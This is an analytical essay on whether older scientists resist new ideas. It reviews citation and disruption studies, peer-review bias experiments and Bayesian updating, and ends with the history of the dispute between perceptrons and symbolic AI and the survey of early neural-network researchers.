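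However, papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to try newer ideas, more so than papers by teams of young scientists. This is hard to explain if experience simply makes people resistant. The last author usually runs the laboratory, so many of these experienced scientists must have been willing to fund work on new ideas and put their names to it.

Like the studies of successful revolutions, this measure mostly misses ideas that failed, because a phrase becomes common only if the idea catches on. It also counts every use of a phrase, even by a team that tested the idea and rejected it. The EDU Ledger's *Less established researchers more prone to try out new ideas* quotes Packalen and Bhattacharya as suggesting that "perhaps Charles Darwin and Max Planck were right". But Darwin and Planck were writing about which scientists a new theory could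 persuade, and a phrase in an abstract shows only what someone worked on.

### Older references and the charge of criticism

*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) examines what scientists cite. Its main results cover about 1.1 million people who had published at least ten papers over twenty years or more. The average age of the works they cited rose by about one month for every year of their careers, from eight years at the start to twelve after four decades. Computer scientists cited the newest work of any field, about seven years old on average, but that average rose over their careers at roughly the usual rate. Scientists who worked with younger colleagues, changed institutions or took up new topics cited newer work than those who did not.

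Earlier studies differ on what this means. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that professors begin to cite older literature at about age 41. But *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (Milojević, 2012) found that senior authors in leading journals generally kept up with recent work as well as junior authors did, while also citing more of the old foundational papers. Those extra citations raise the average age of a reference list even if its author keeps up with new work.

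Cui and colleagues argued that ageing scientists defend old ideas against new ones. They used a language model to sort about 236 million citations by purpose and treated those labelled "compare/contrast" as critical. The share of a scientist's papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over thirty years, and these citations tended to refer to work by younger people.

This is weak evidence of hostility, because scientists also compare their results with work they admire, for example by reporting that a new test detected 90% of cases where an earlier one detected 85%. Cui and colleagues are also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. They say in the main text that criticism increases with age, but in the supplementary methods they describe a significant negative relationship between the two once they account for team size and the average age of the field.

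### The 2026 study and its critics

In May 2026 Cui, Wu and Evans, now with Yiling Lin, published a larger study in *Science*. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that the study covers 12.5 million scholars and separates two kinds of creativity. As scientists' careers went on, their papers became more likely to combine previously unconnected work (novelty) but less likely to replace older work (disruption). Evans told Steimer that older scientists "are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". Wu was milder, telling Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, "Aging people are not less creative, they are just creative differently".

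The claim about disruption depends on an index calculated from later citations:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the paper made earlier work obsolete, and −1 that it built on that work.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that a paper can score well without much influence. For example, if two later papers cite only the paper and a third cites both it and its references, the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Using the *Science* study's own data, they found that the countries with the highest share of disruptive papers were Iraq, at 57.5%, and Nigeria, at 56%. China had 26.9%, although scientists in all three countries had about the same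 average career age. This suggests that the index is picking up something other than scientific breakthroughs, such as a preference for local references.

Larrègue and Gingras also dispute the study's claim that American scientists began citing older work because the United States ended mandatory retirement for professors in 1994. The average age of references had been rising in both the United States and Britain for years before that, and it did not jump afterwards. They accept that younger and older researchers have different citing habits, but they think nobody has shown what the difference means.

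Their objections seriously weaken the comparison between countries and the argument about retirement, but the basic link with career age holds up better. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also questions whether the index measures the ability to produce foundational work, but several alternative citation measures it tested also fell with academic age. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found, however, that scientists who kept exploring different fields stayed innovative throughout their careers, and only those who remained specialised declined. Time spent on the same subject may therefore matter more than career length, although scientists who like to explore may have been different from the start.

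### Teams with many beginners

Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, studied researchers at the start of their careers. They analysed 28 million articles from 1971 to 2020 and calculated the share of each paper's authors who had never published before. Papers with a larger share of beginners were more disruptive in every decade and in all 146 disciplines with enough data.

The relationship is real but very weak. With a correlation of 0.11, the share of beginners explains about 1% of the variation in disruption. For authors in the first ten years after their debut, the correlation was almost exactly zero, so the result applies to first-time authors, not to young scientists in general. Kamal and Baten do not claim that the beginners caused the disruption. For example, a supervisor may give beginners an unusual side project because nobody's career depends on it.

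Their other results appear to conflict with those of Cui and colleagues. Teams with more beginners cited less popular work, but not newer work. They also combined sources in unusual ways more often, while teams with more senior authors did so less often. The *Science* study, however, found that such combinations became more common as a scientist's career progressed. Both could be right, since one study compares teams and the other follows individuals, but neither supports a simple rule about age and originality.

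The data may also be flawed. In August 2026 *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues of a well-known 2023 finding that science is becoming less disruptive. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* explains that a paper with no recorded references gets the highest disruption score once anyone cites it. When Holst and colleagues checked a sample of such papers, 93% did have references, which the database had missed. The original researchers replied that they still see a meaningful decline after making the suggested corrections. Kamal and Baten took their scores from SciSciNet, one of the databases in this dispute. If it misses references more often in the kinds of publication where beginners start out, some of the beginners' apparent disruption comes from those missing references. Kamal and Baten's result for unusual combinations is less vulnerable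 to this error because it excludes papers with fewer than two recorded references.

### Changing topic without changing one's mind

Publication records can show what scientists work on, what they cite and when they enter or leave a field, but not what they believe. Scientists' beliefs can change without a change in their publications, and vice versa.

Two imaginary computational linguists are each 25 years into their careers in 2015. Both study hand-written grammars, cite work that is nine years old on average, and think neural networks will never understand language.

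The first linguist never changes this opinion. But grants and students are moving to neural networks, so by 2020 all of this linguist's papers are about neural networks. They use many recent terms, and their average reference is three years old. In 2018 a neural translation system wins over the second linguist, who now expects neural networks to overtake grammars completely. But this linguist will retire in 2021 and has two doctoral students who need to finish theses on grammar, and so continues to publish the same kind of paper. By 2020 the average reference in these papers is about nine years and five months old, which matches the rule of one month per year.

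| | First linguist | Second linguist |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of neural networks, 2015 to 2020 | Doubtful throughout | Changes from doubtful to convinced |
| Topic in 2020 | Neural networks | Grammars |
| Average age of references in 2020 | 3 years | 9 years 5 months |
| New terms in abstracts | Many | Few |
| How the publication record looks | Open to new ideas | Attached to old ones |

A paper's references may not reflect its author's choices. According to Pittwire, Wu and colleagues compared preprints with the published versions and found that older reviewers push authors towards older citations.

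People tend to work on what they expect to succeed, so a researcher's choice of topic is some evidence of belief. But it is likely to make older researchers seem more sceptical of a new method than they are, and younger ones more enthusiastic. Senior researchers have less time to benefit from retraining, so those who have been persuaded will often keep working on their old methods. A doctoral student who doubts the fashionable method may have to use it anyway to get a job.

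## Experiments on how scientists judge work that contradicts their own

An experimenter can test whether scientists judge evidence more harshly when they dislike its conclusion by showing them versions of a study that differ only in their results. Any systematic difference in their ratings must then come from the results. This tests paradigm attachment more directly than ages or publication records can.

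### One manuscript, several results

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 psychologists who had reviewed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists often used rewards to change how people act, but critics had begun to argue that rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. The manuscript described an invented experiment on this question, in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. In one version, the results favoured rewards. In another, Mahoney swapped the data for the rewarded and unrewarded children, so that the results favoured the critics. Other reviewers received versions with ambiguous results or no results.

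Mahoney received 67 reviews. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the method 4.2 on average when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they contradicted it. Reviewers who saw no results gave it 3.4. Publication recommendations showed a similar gap, 3.2 versus 1.8. Both gaps are large, at about 0.8 standard deviations, but they come from only 26 reviewers.

The manuscript also mistakenly described dividing eight children into three equal groups. Ten of the 14 reviewers who saw unwelcome results noticed the mistake, compared with three of the 12 who saw welcome ones.

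The reviewers usually rejected papers with ambiguous results, even when the results were presented as support for behaviourism, the reviewers' own side. They also disagreed with one another so much that it would be hard to detect bias from any single review. Their agreement on the quality of the method was 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement, but they had expected 0.69.

Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for rather than asking them. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes an experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues that took the reviewers' politics into account. Psychologists reviewed a paper comparing students who had occupied a campus building with students who had not. Left-leaning reviewers rated the paper higher when it reported that the occupiers had greater well-being.

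Reviewers can also treat papers unequally without being attached to a theory. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals one of two versions of a clinical trial paper. One version reported a positive finding, and the other reported no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave its methods lower scores. A preference for positive findings doesn't easily explain Mahoney's result, because both of Mahoney's main versions reported a clear effect. But Emerson's result does mean that finding more faults in one paper than in another is, on its own, poor evidence of attachment to a theory.

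### Believers and sceptics

Unlike Mahoney, who tested one side of a dispute, Jonathan Koehler tested both sides in 1993. The dispute was over extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to gain information without using the senses. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the research, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, asking them to evaluate an invented ESP study. About 38% of the parapsychologists (roughly 74 people) and 30% of the sceptics (roughly 39) replied. Koehler varied both the quality of the study and whether its results supported ESP.

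Both groups gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them. The sceptics did so somewhat more, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Their written comments were less one-sided. Most comments from both groups were negative, and the sceptics criticised the well-designed study less than the poor one.

Koehler also ran an experiment with 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences, who too preferred studies that agreed with their beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong. In both experiments, the preference affected overall judgements of quality more than specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010), in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, reported further evidence of this bias among psychologists who judged abstracts. Abstracts give few details about the method, so readers have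 more reason to rely on their existing beliefs.

### When it is reasonable to doubt a surprising result

Relying on existing beliefs is sometimes reasonable. If a student's thermometer shows water boiling at 60°C at sea level, the sensible conclusion is that the thermometer is broken. LMU Munich's *Polarization and disagreement* explains that background beliefs should influence how people read evidence, and that bias begins when this influence is too strong. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a way to calculate how much influence is justified.

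Suppose a reviewer who is 90% confident in a theory reads a study that contradicts it. Based on the method alone, the reviewer would give the study an 80% chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 95% of the time, and an unsound one gets it 50% of the time.

A sound study would contradict the theory with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. An unsound one would do so with probability 0.5. The chance that this study is sound is now:

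(0.8 × 0.14) / (0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.53

| | Chance that the study is sound | Confidence in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the result | 80% | 90% |
| If the result supports the theory | 87% | 98% |
| If the result contradicts the theory | 53% | 59% |

A perfectly rational reviewer would therefore rate the same method much lower after an unwelcome result, as Mahoney's and Koehler's participants did. For this reason, Koehler argued that the pattern in the ESP experiment might be defensible.

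But the reviewer's confidence in the theory also has to fall, from 90% to 59%. After a second, independent study with the same result, it should fall to 19%. A reviewer who dismisses both studies and remains 90% confident is biased by this standard.

A less obvious error is to count the surprise twice. The reviewer lowers the chance that the study is sound to 53% because of its result, then weighs the result as if 53% had been the estimate before seeing it. This leaves the reviewer 76% confident in the theory. The correct figure is 59%, which already allows for the possibility that the study is unsound.

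A reviewer who began undecided, at 50%, should still think the study 80% likely to be sound whatever its result. If such a reviewer rates it lower after one result than after the other, prior knowledge can't be the reason.

The calculation assumes the initial 90% confidence. A parapsychologist and a sceptic who are each 90% sure of opposite conclusions could both apply it correctly and discount each other's studies, though at least one of them was badly wrong from the start. To judge whether the discounting is justified, an outsider has to ask what evidence supported the initial confidence.

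Mahoney did not measure how confident the reviewers were beforehand or whether they changed their minds, so the experiment can't separate reasonable discounting from bias. The reviewers' attention to the impossible group sizes is also ambiguous, because checking a surprising paper more carefully is reasonable, but the mistake was just as serious in the papers they liked.

### Beliefs before and after a replication

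A much larger study, *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs after Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), did measure beliefs. Psychologists read about published findings that other teams were about to retest, then estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was nontrivial (larger than 0.1 standard deviations). A year or more later, they saw the retest results and gave new estimates. The analysis covered 1,096 people.

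McDiarmid used Bayes' theorem to calculate how much each person's beliefs should have changed. For example, someone might estimate an effect at 0.25 standard deviations and be 85% sure that it is more than trivial. If a large replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, that person's confidence should fall to 27%.

When the new evidence should have lowered the psychologists' confidence, their confidence fell from 63% to 28% on average, while the calculated figure was 5%. When the evidence should have raised their confidence, it rose from 68% to 80%, while the calculated figure was 97%. They therefore made about 60% of the calculated downward change and 40% of the upward one. Doubts about the replications might explain part of the shortfall, since the calculation assumes that people trust them. But even those who gave a replication the best possible ratings ended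 up at 17% when they should have been at 4%.

Attachment explains little of this. Some participants rated the replications' methods before learning the results, so McDiarmid could check whether believers became more critical of the methods after an unwelcome result. There was little sign that they did, although the data could not rule out a small effect. Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how much they wanted each finding to hold up. Among those who began equally confident, people one point higher on the scale were only about two percentage points more confident in the finding after a failed replication.

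These results suggest that psychologists are slow to change their minds in either direction, regardless of what they want to be true. McDiarmid's study deserves more weight than Mahoney's on this question because it was far larger and measured beliefs directly. But McDiarmid assigned the findings to the participants, so most were probably judging other people's work. A scientist whose own best-known result has just failed may react differently.

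### Researchers who produce the evidence

Attachment may matter more when scientists run studies than when they read them. In trials that compare two kinds of psychotherapy, the one the investigators favour tends to do better, a pattern known as researcher allegiance. In 1999 Lester Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 such comparisons, measuring allegiance from the investigators' writings, their own ratings and their colleagues' ratings. Combined, these measures correlated at 0.85 with the results. In 2013 Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of only about 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in results.

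The later figure is more reliable because it draws on many more trials, but it doesn't prove that allegiance distorts results. Investigators may favour a therapy because it worked in earlier trials, or they may be better at delivering the one they know.

Recording investigators' beliefs before a study begins makes it easier to check for this problem. *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* describes how Kekecs and colleagues repeated an experiment by Daryl Bem that had appeared to show people sensing the future. All the key investigators first completed a questionnaire on belief in the paranormal. Across ten laboratories and 37,836 trials, participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, no better than chance.

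Another approach is to give many teams the same data and see whether their prior views predict what they find. Because the data are the same, differences in how well the teams ran an experiment can't explain the results. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained why their estimates differed.

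Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies (*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*). The answers ranged from large negative to large positive effects, and again the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. Some of the disagreement came from the task, because teams could choose among several measures of immigration and six areas of policy, from pensions to housing, and so were partly answering different questions (Engzell, 2023, *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*).

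Borjas and Breznau reached the opposite conclusion about researchers' views when they re-analysed the results of 71 of these teams in 2026. Before the teams saw the data, their members had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. After statistical adjustments, the gap between them was as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all estimates.

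Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 analysis missed this because it controlled for the teams' choice of statistical methods. This is a good objection, because if political views affect results by influencing which method a team chooses, comparing only teams that chose the same method will hide the effect.

But Borjas and Breznau's own result depends heavily on another adjustment, a control for academic discipline. The unadjusted averages for the two sides barely differed, and the gap became large only after this control was added. It compares each team only with others from the same discipline or mix of disciplines, so a team with a unique mix has no comparison and drops out. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) found that four teams, with 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis, had in effect dropped out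 this way. When they restored these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary on the dispute, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis and found no clear effect in 81.

In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions. Either way, the finding is weak evidence, because it depends on how four teams are classified and only nine teams opposed immigration. The study also concerned political preferences, which may affect research differently from loyalty to a scientific method.

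### Career stage and AI researchers

None of these studies found that attachment grows with career stage, and most did not test it. McDiarmid recorded participants' ages and career positions, but none of the study's eight hypotheses concerned them. Koehler's experiment is more informative because its participants were graduate students. They preferred evidence that agreed with their beliefs even though they had barely begun their careers, so the preference doesn't require decades of investment in a theory.

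None of these studies tested how AI researchers judge evidence about AI. An experimenter could recruit junior and senior researchers who trained in symbolic AI or in neural networks, and show them all the same test of a language model. The researchers would rate the test's method and say how confident they are that such models can reason. The experimenter would then tell each of them, at random, that the model had passed or failed, and ask both questions again. If senior researchers changed their minds less than juniors who had started out equally confident, and lowered their ratings of the method more after an unwelcome result, that would be evidence that attachment grows with career stage.

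## The dispute between symbolic AI and neural networks, 1958 to the 1990s

AI has already had one long dispute between researchers committed to rival methods. Most of the field gave up on neural networks in the 1960s and turned to symbolic AI, then many researchers returned to them in the 1980s. Poor results and a shortage of money contributed to the decline of neural networks, although people often say that symbolic researchers suppressed a good idea out of attachment to their own methods. The history is detailed enough to separate these causes, at least roughly. The fullest account is the sociologist Mikel Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), for which he interviewed many of the participants.

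### How a perceptron learns

In 1958 the US Navy announced the perceptron, a learning machine invented by Frank Rosenblatt. An early version, the Mark 1, had a 20-by-20 grid of sensors, 512 "association units" and eight output units. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 sensors. Only the connections from the association units to the output units could change. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, added the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold.

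Rosenblatt trained the machine by giving it examples and correcting its mistakes. The procedure raised the weights on an output unit's active connections if the unit failed to fire when it should have, and lowered them if it fired when it should not have. Rosenblatt showed that this procedure would find a correct set of weights, if one existed, after a finite number of corrections.

For some tasks, no suitable weights and threshold exist. The simplest is exclusive-or, in which a unit with two inputs should fire if exactly one of them is on. The unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t.

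| First input | Second input | Should it fire? | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t cannot be negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. The last row requires the opposite, so no amount of training can satisfy both.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit's threshold is 0.5. With one input on, the total is 1, so the output unit fires. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output unit does not fire.

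Researchers knew early on that single-layer networks, which have one layer of adjustable connections, were limited. In a 1961 review that Olazaran quotes, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show this. Hawkins added that more layers would remove the limits, but nobody had found a general way to train them.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of single-layer machines. Their results went well beyond exclusive-or. A single association unit can compute exclusive-or if it receives both inputs, so they asked how much of a picture each unit needs to receive. If one unit needs the whole picture, dividing the work among many simple units achieves little.

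They proved that this happens with parity, the task of telling whether the number of active points is odd or even. (Exclusive-or is parity for two points.) At least one association unit has to receive a signal from every point on the grid. They also proved that for connectedness, telling whether the active points form a single object, the number of points a unit must receive signals from grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

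A drawing of three long horizontal bars, one above another, shows why connectedness is hard. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go to the top bar, the bottom bar is loose and the drawing is in two pieces. Moving just one link down, whether the left or the right, makes the drawing a single piece. Moving both leaves the top bar loose, so the drawing is in two pieces again.

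If no association unit receives input from both ends, moving the left link changes the output unit's total by the same amount wherever the right link is. The change must be positive, because it has to lift the total above the threshold. The same is true of the right link. Moving both links therefore raises the total even further, and the machine wrongly reports a single piece.

Supporters of neural networks questioned the relevance of these proofs, not their correctness. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception does not need to either. This is a good answer for parity but a weaker one for connectedness, because people can usually see easily where one object stops and another begins. Rosenblatt had listed separating a figure from its background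 among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

Block also objected that Rosenblatt's group regarded the single-layer machine as a "temporary handhold" on the way to deeper networks. Minsky and Papert had proved almost nothing about deeper networks. They offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end.

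Minsky and Papert's possible bias matters much more for their guess than for their theorems, because anyone with the training could check a proof, but a reader who accepted the guess was trusting the two men's judgement. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that "some hostility" lay behind the research, along with a belief that neural network research was wasting money and effort on misleading practical applications.

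Papert also maintained that more than half the book was about what perceptrons could do, and that AI researchers had misused it because they wanted a verdict on whole classes of machine. Minsky had claimed a larger effect for the book in 1981, when he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and "our book put a stop to those". The earlier remark is probably the better guide to how the two men saw the book's effect, because by 1988 neural networks were popular again and, as Olazaran points out, the two had reason to distance themselves from the rejection of the field.

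Both had worked on neural networks before attacking them, so they were not defending the method they had started with either. Charles Rosen, who led rival research at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), suspected that Minsky resented seeing a newcomer become famous in a field Minsky had abandoned for lack of success. If so, the motive was personal rivalry and had little to do with his own training.

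### Why the research declined before the book appeared

According to Olazaran, two of the three main American neural-network projects of the early 1960s had stopped before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group had moved on to adaptive filters and antennas, where its methods worked well. The SRI group had lost its neural-network funding in 1966 and switched to a symbolic robot called Shakey. These dates don't fit the standard story that the book ended neural-network research. Papert retells that story as a version of *Snow White*, with Minsky and himself as the huntsmen sent to kill neural networks so that symbolic AI could keep the government's money.

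Both groups had tried to train networks with more than one adjustable layer, without much success. Rosenblatt had also struggled with this, and included it in a list of fifteen unsolved problems he published in 1962. These researchers knew from their own work that their machines were in trouble. But Minsky had been making his case at conferences since the late 1950s, so his arguments could have done damage long before he and Papert published their book.

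The influence of funding is harder to separate from that of evidence. The armed forces at first paid for both approaches. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the Navy funded Rosenblatt, while the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research supported Minsky's early work. Funding later became unequal, with money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) going to symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that its grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants "well before" the book, and thought this was because Rosenblatt did not promise big practical results.

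Some of Rosenblatt's difficulties were unrelated to the merits of perceptrons. He never received a security clearance, apparently because of his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War. Late in his life he also lost funding because of the Mansfield Amendment, which required Pentagon research to have direct military relevance. But funders also cared about disappointing results. Marshall Yovits, who had supported the perceptron at the Office of Naval Research, recalled a general feeling that it worked in a simple way and "didn't really have any future". After the funding ended, few people remained to produce results that might have changed this opinion.

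The computers of the time were another limit. Yovits thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with 1960s hardware, but Papert argued that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and could have been done in 1970 "with ease". Both could be right, since a network large enough to be useful needs far more computing power than one that only shows a deeper network can learn. Researchers in 1970 lacked a widely known training method for such a demonstration.

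In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that people came to believe Minsky and Papert had ruled out further progress because symbolic AI was gaining institutional power. This persuasively explains how a guess came to be treated as a proof. Olazaran's thesis goes further and denies that one side's technical superiority can explain how a scientific controversy ends, on the grounds that scientists decide what counts as superior only by ending it. Olazaran assumes this from the outset, so the research cannot test it. Some of the evidence in the thesis counts against it, since several groups that wanted deeper networks to work spent years on them and failed, which gave uncommitted researchers a good reason to try something else.

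### Backpropagation and the revival

Deeper networks are hard to train because the correct answers are known for the output units but not for the hidden units. Rosenblatt had suggested sending the errors backwards through the network, which he called a "back-propagating" procedure, but he had no adequate theory of how to do it. The units of the time were also all-or-nothing, so a small change in a weight usually left a unit's output unchanged and did not show which way to adjust the weight.

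Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams solved both problems in their 1986 paper on backpropagation. They used units whose output, o, rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and calculated an error signal, δ, for each one. Leaving out a constant, the rules are:

output unit: δ = o(1 − o) × (correct output − o)

hidden unit: δ = o(1 − o) × sum of (δ of each output unit × weight of the connection to it)

change in a weight = learning rate × δ of the receiving unit × signal on the connection

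Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0.5 and connects with a weight of 2 to one output unit, whose error signal is 0.1. The hidden unit's error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.05. It is positive, so the procedure strengthens the active connections into the hidden unit, which will respond a little more strongly next time. The same calculation extends to networks with more layers.

The method could learn exclusive-or, although Papert pointed out that one network needed 2,232 training steps to master four cases.

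Paul Werbos had worked out an equivalent method in the early 1970s as a doctoral student at Harvard. Werbos told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and explained that it offered a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, but that Minsky called it unpromising. Minsky, who also remembered the idea, told Olazaran that it was "certainly trivial", that it learned slowly, and that such methods usually got stuck on a mediocre solution.

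This episode is the closest the history comes to a direct test of paradigm attachment, because a leading opponent saw the missing method and rejected it. The rejection is consistent with attachment but does not prove it. The concerns about speed were reasonable given the computers of 1970. Werbos's thesis committee at Harvard, which had no book to defend, was also unenthusiastic and accepted the method only after he applied it to political science. Both men were also recalling the meeting almost twenty years later, when each had an interest in how others saw it.

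Minsky and Papert were still active during the revival, so it did not depend on opponents dying. In 1988 they reissued *Perceptrons* with a new chapter attacking the new networks. They warned that the successes all came from toy problems and that, in Papert's words, networks "scale very badly", but this time researchers kept working on them.

### Objections from thought and language

Other critics argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of theory of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity. A symbolic system explains it easily, since both thoughts use the same three symbols and the same rule for combining them. But a network could learn to represent one thought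 and not the other, so they argued that something more than the network must explain why people who can think one can also think the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network can't explain systematicity unless it has symbols with parts that it can recombine. A network that has them, they argued, is a symbolic system, and connectionism describes only the hardware it runs on. The best reply is that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can easily write a symbolic program that handles "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Each side therefore has to explain why minds have the systematic version of the architecture it proposes.

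Later experiments gave some support to both sides. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands into sequences of actions. The networks learned "jump" only by itself but saw other verbs in phrases such as "walk twice". They then interpreted only about 1% of new phrases with "jump" correctly. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a network trained on a long series of small invented languages could recombine new words about as well as people did. So a standard network did not gain systematicity automatically, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had said, but a network could acquire it through training.

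The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince made a more detailed attack, aimed at a network that Rumelhart and James McClelland had built to learn the past tenses of English verbs. Children often say "went" at first, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". Psychologists had explained that children discover the "-ed" rule and apply it too widely. The network made the same kind of temporary mistake without an explicit rule.

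In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince argued that the network's mistakes with irregular verbs came from its training schedule. The network first learned ten verbs, eight of them irregular. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 more, most of them regular, and the network temporarily began adding "-ed" to irregular verbs. Records of children's speech showed no such sudden change in the verbs children used. After training, the network also got about a third of new regular verbs wrong, and produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because it worked only from sounds, it could not give "ring" and "wring" their different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung".

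These were strong objections to that network, but some did not apply to neural networks in general. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a modern network could learn nearly all the verbs in its training set and correctly inflect nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen. Other researchers then found that such networks were a poor match for how people inflect invented verbs. Pinker came to accept that something like a network handles irregular verbs, with a rule for the regular ones.

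### A survey of neural-network researchers

The published arguments come from a small number of prominent people. In 1990 Michael Rappa of MIT and Koenraad Debackere of Ghent University surveyed researchers across the wider field, including many who had joined before it was respectable. They report part of the results in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (1991).

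Rappa and Debackere identified more than 3,000 people who had published on neural networks in 1988 or 1989, and sent a twelve-page questionnaire to the 2,037 whose addresses they could find. They received 720 responses, a response rate of 38.4%. The respondents resembled the full list in country, type of institution and discipline. Rappa and Debackere classified the quarter of respondents who had entered the field earliest as pioneers and the rest as a control group.

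Nearly 70% of the pioneers were students when they began work on neural networks, compared with about 40% of the control group. For the main analysis, Rappa and Debackere kept only academics and dropped those who had begun in the year they graduated, which left 95 pioneers and 282 people in the control group. In this smaller sample, the share who had begun as students was still nearly 70% for the pioneers but about 54% for the control group, so the gap was much smaller.

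| Academics in the survey | Pioneers | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 95 | 282 |
| Began as students | Nearly 70% | About 54% |
| Average starting age, students | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Average starting age, graduates | 34.3 | 37.0 |

Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much various considerations had influenced their decision to enter the field. Pioneers gave more weight than the control group to the intellectual appeal of neural networks, and less to funding, recognition, the opinions of leading researchers and other people's successes. These differences remained after Rappa and Debackere allowed for age and professional experience.

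Students and graduates, by contrast, gave much the same reasons for entering. Across the whole sample, the only clear differences were that students were less influenced by the availability of funding and by the cost of getting started. Among the pioneers, students were less moved by intellectual appeal than graduates and more attracted by the chance to start a company, neither of which fits the picture of the idealistic young rebel very well.

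Rappa and Debackere also asked how long people would stay in the field if progress continued at its current rate. Pioneers planned to stay for more than ten years, while both students and graduates in the control group planned to stay for two to five. Pioneers also differed from the others on ten of the twelve considerations that might make them leave, but the students and graduates did not differ significantly from each other on any.

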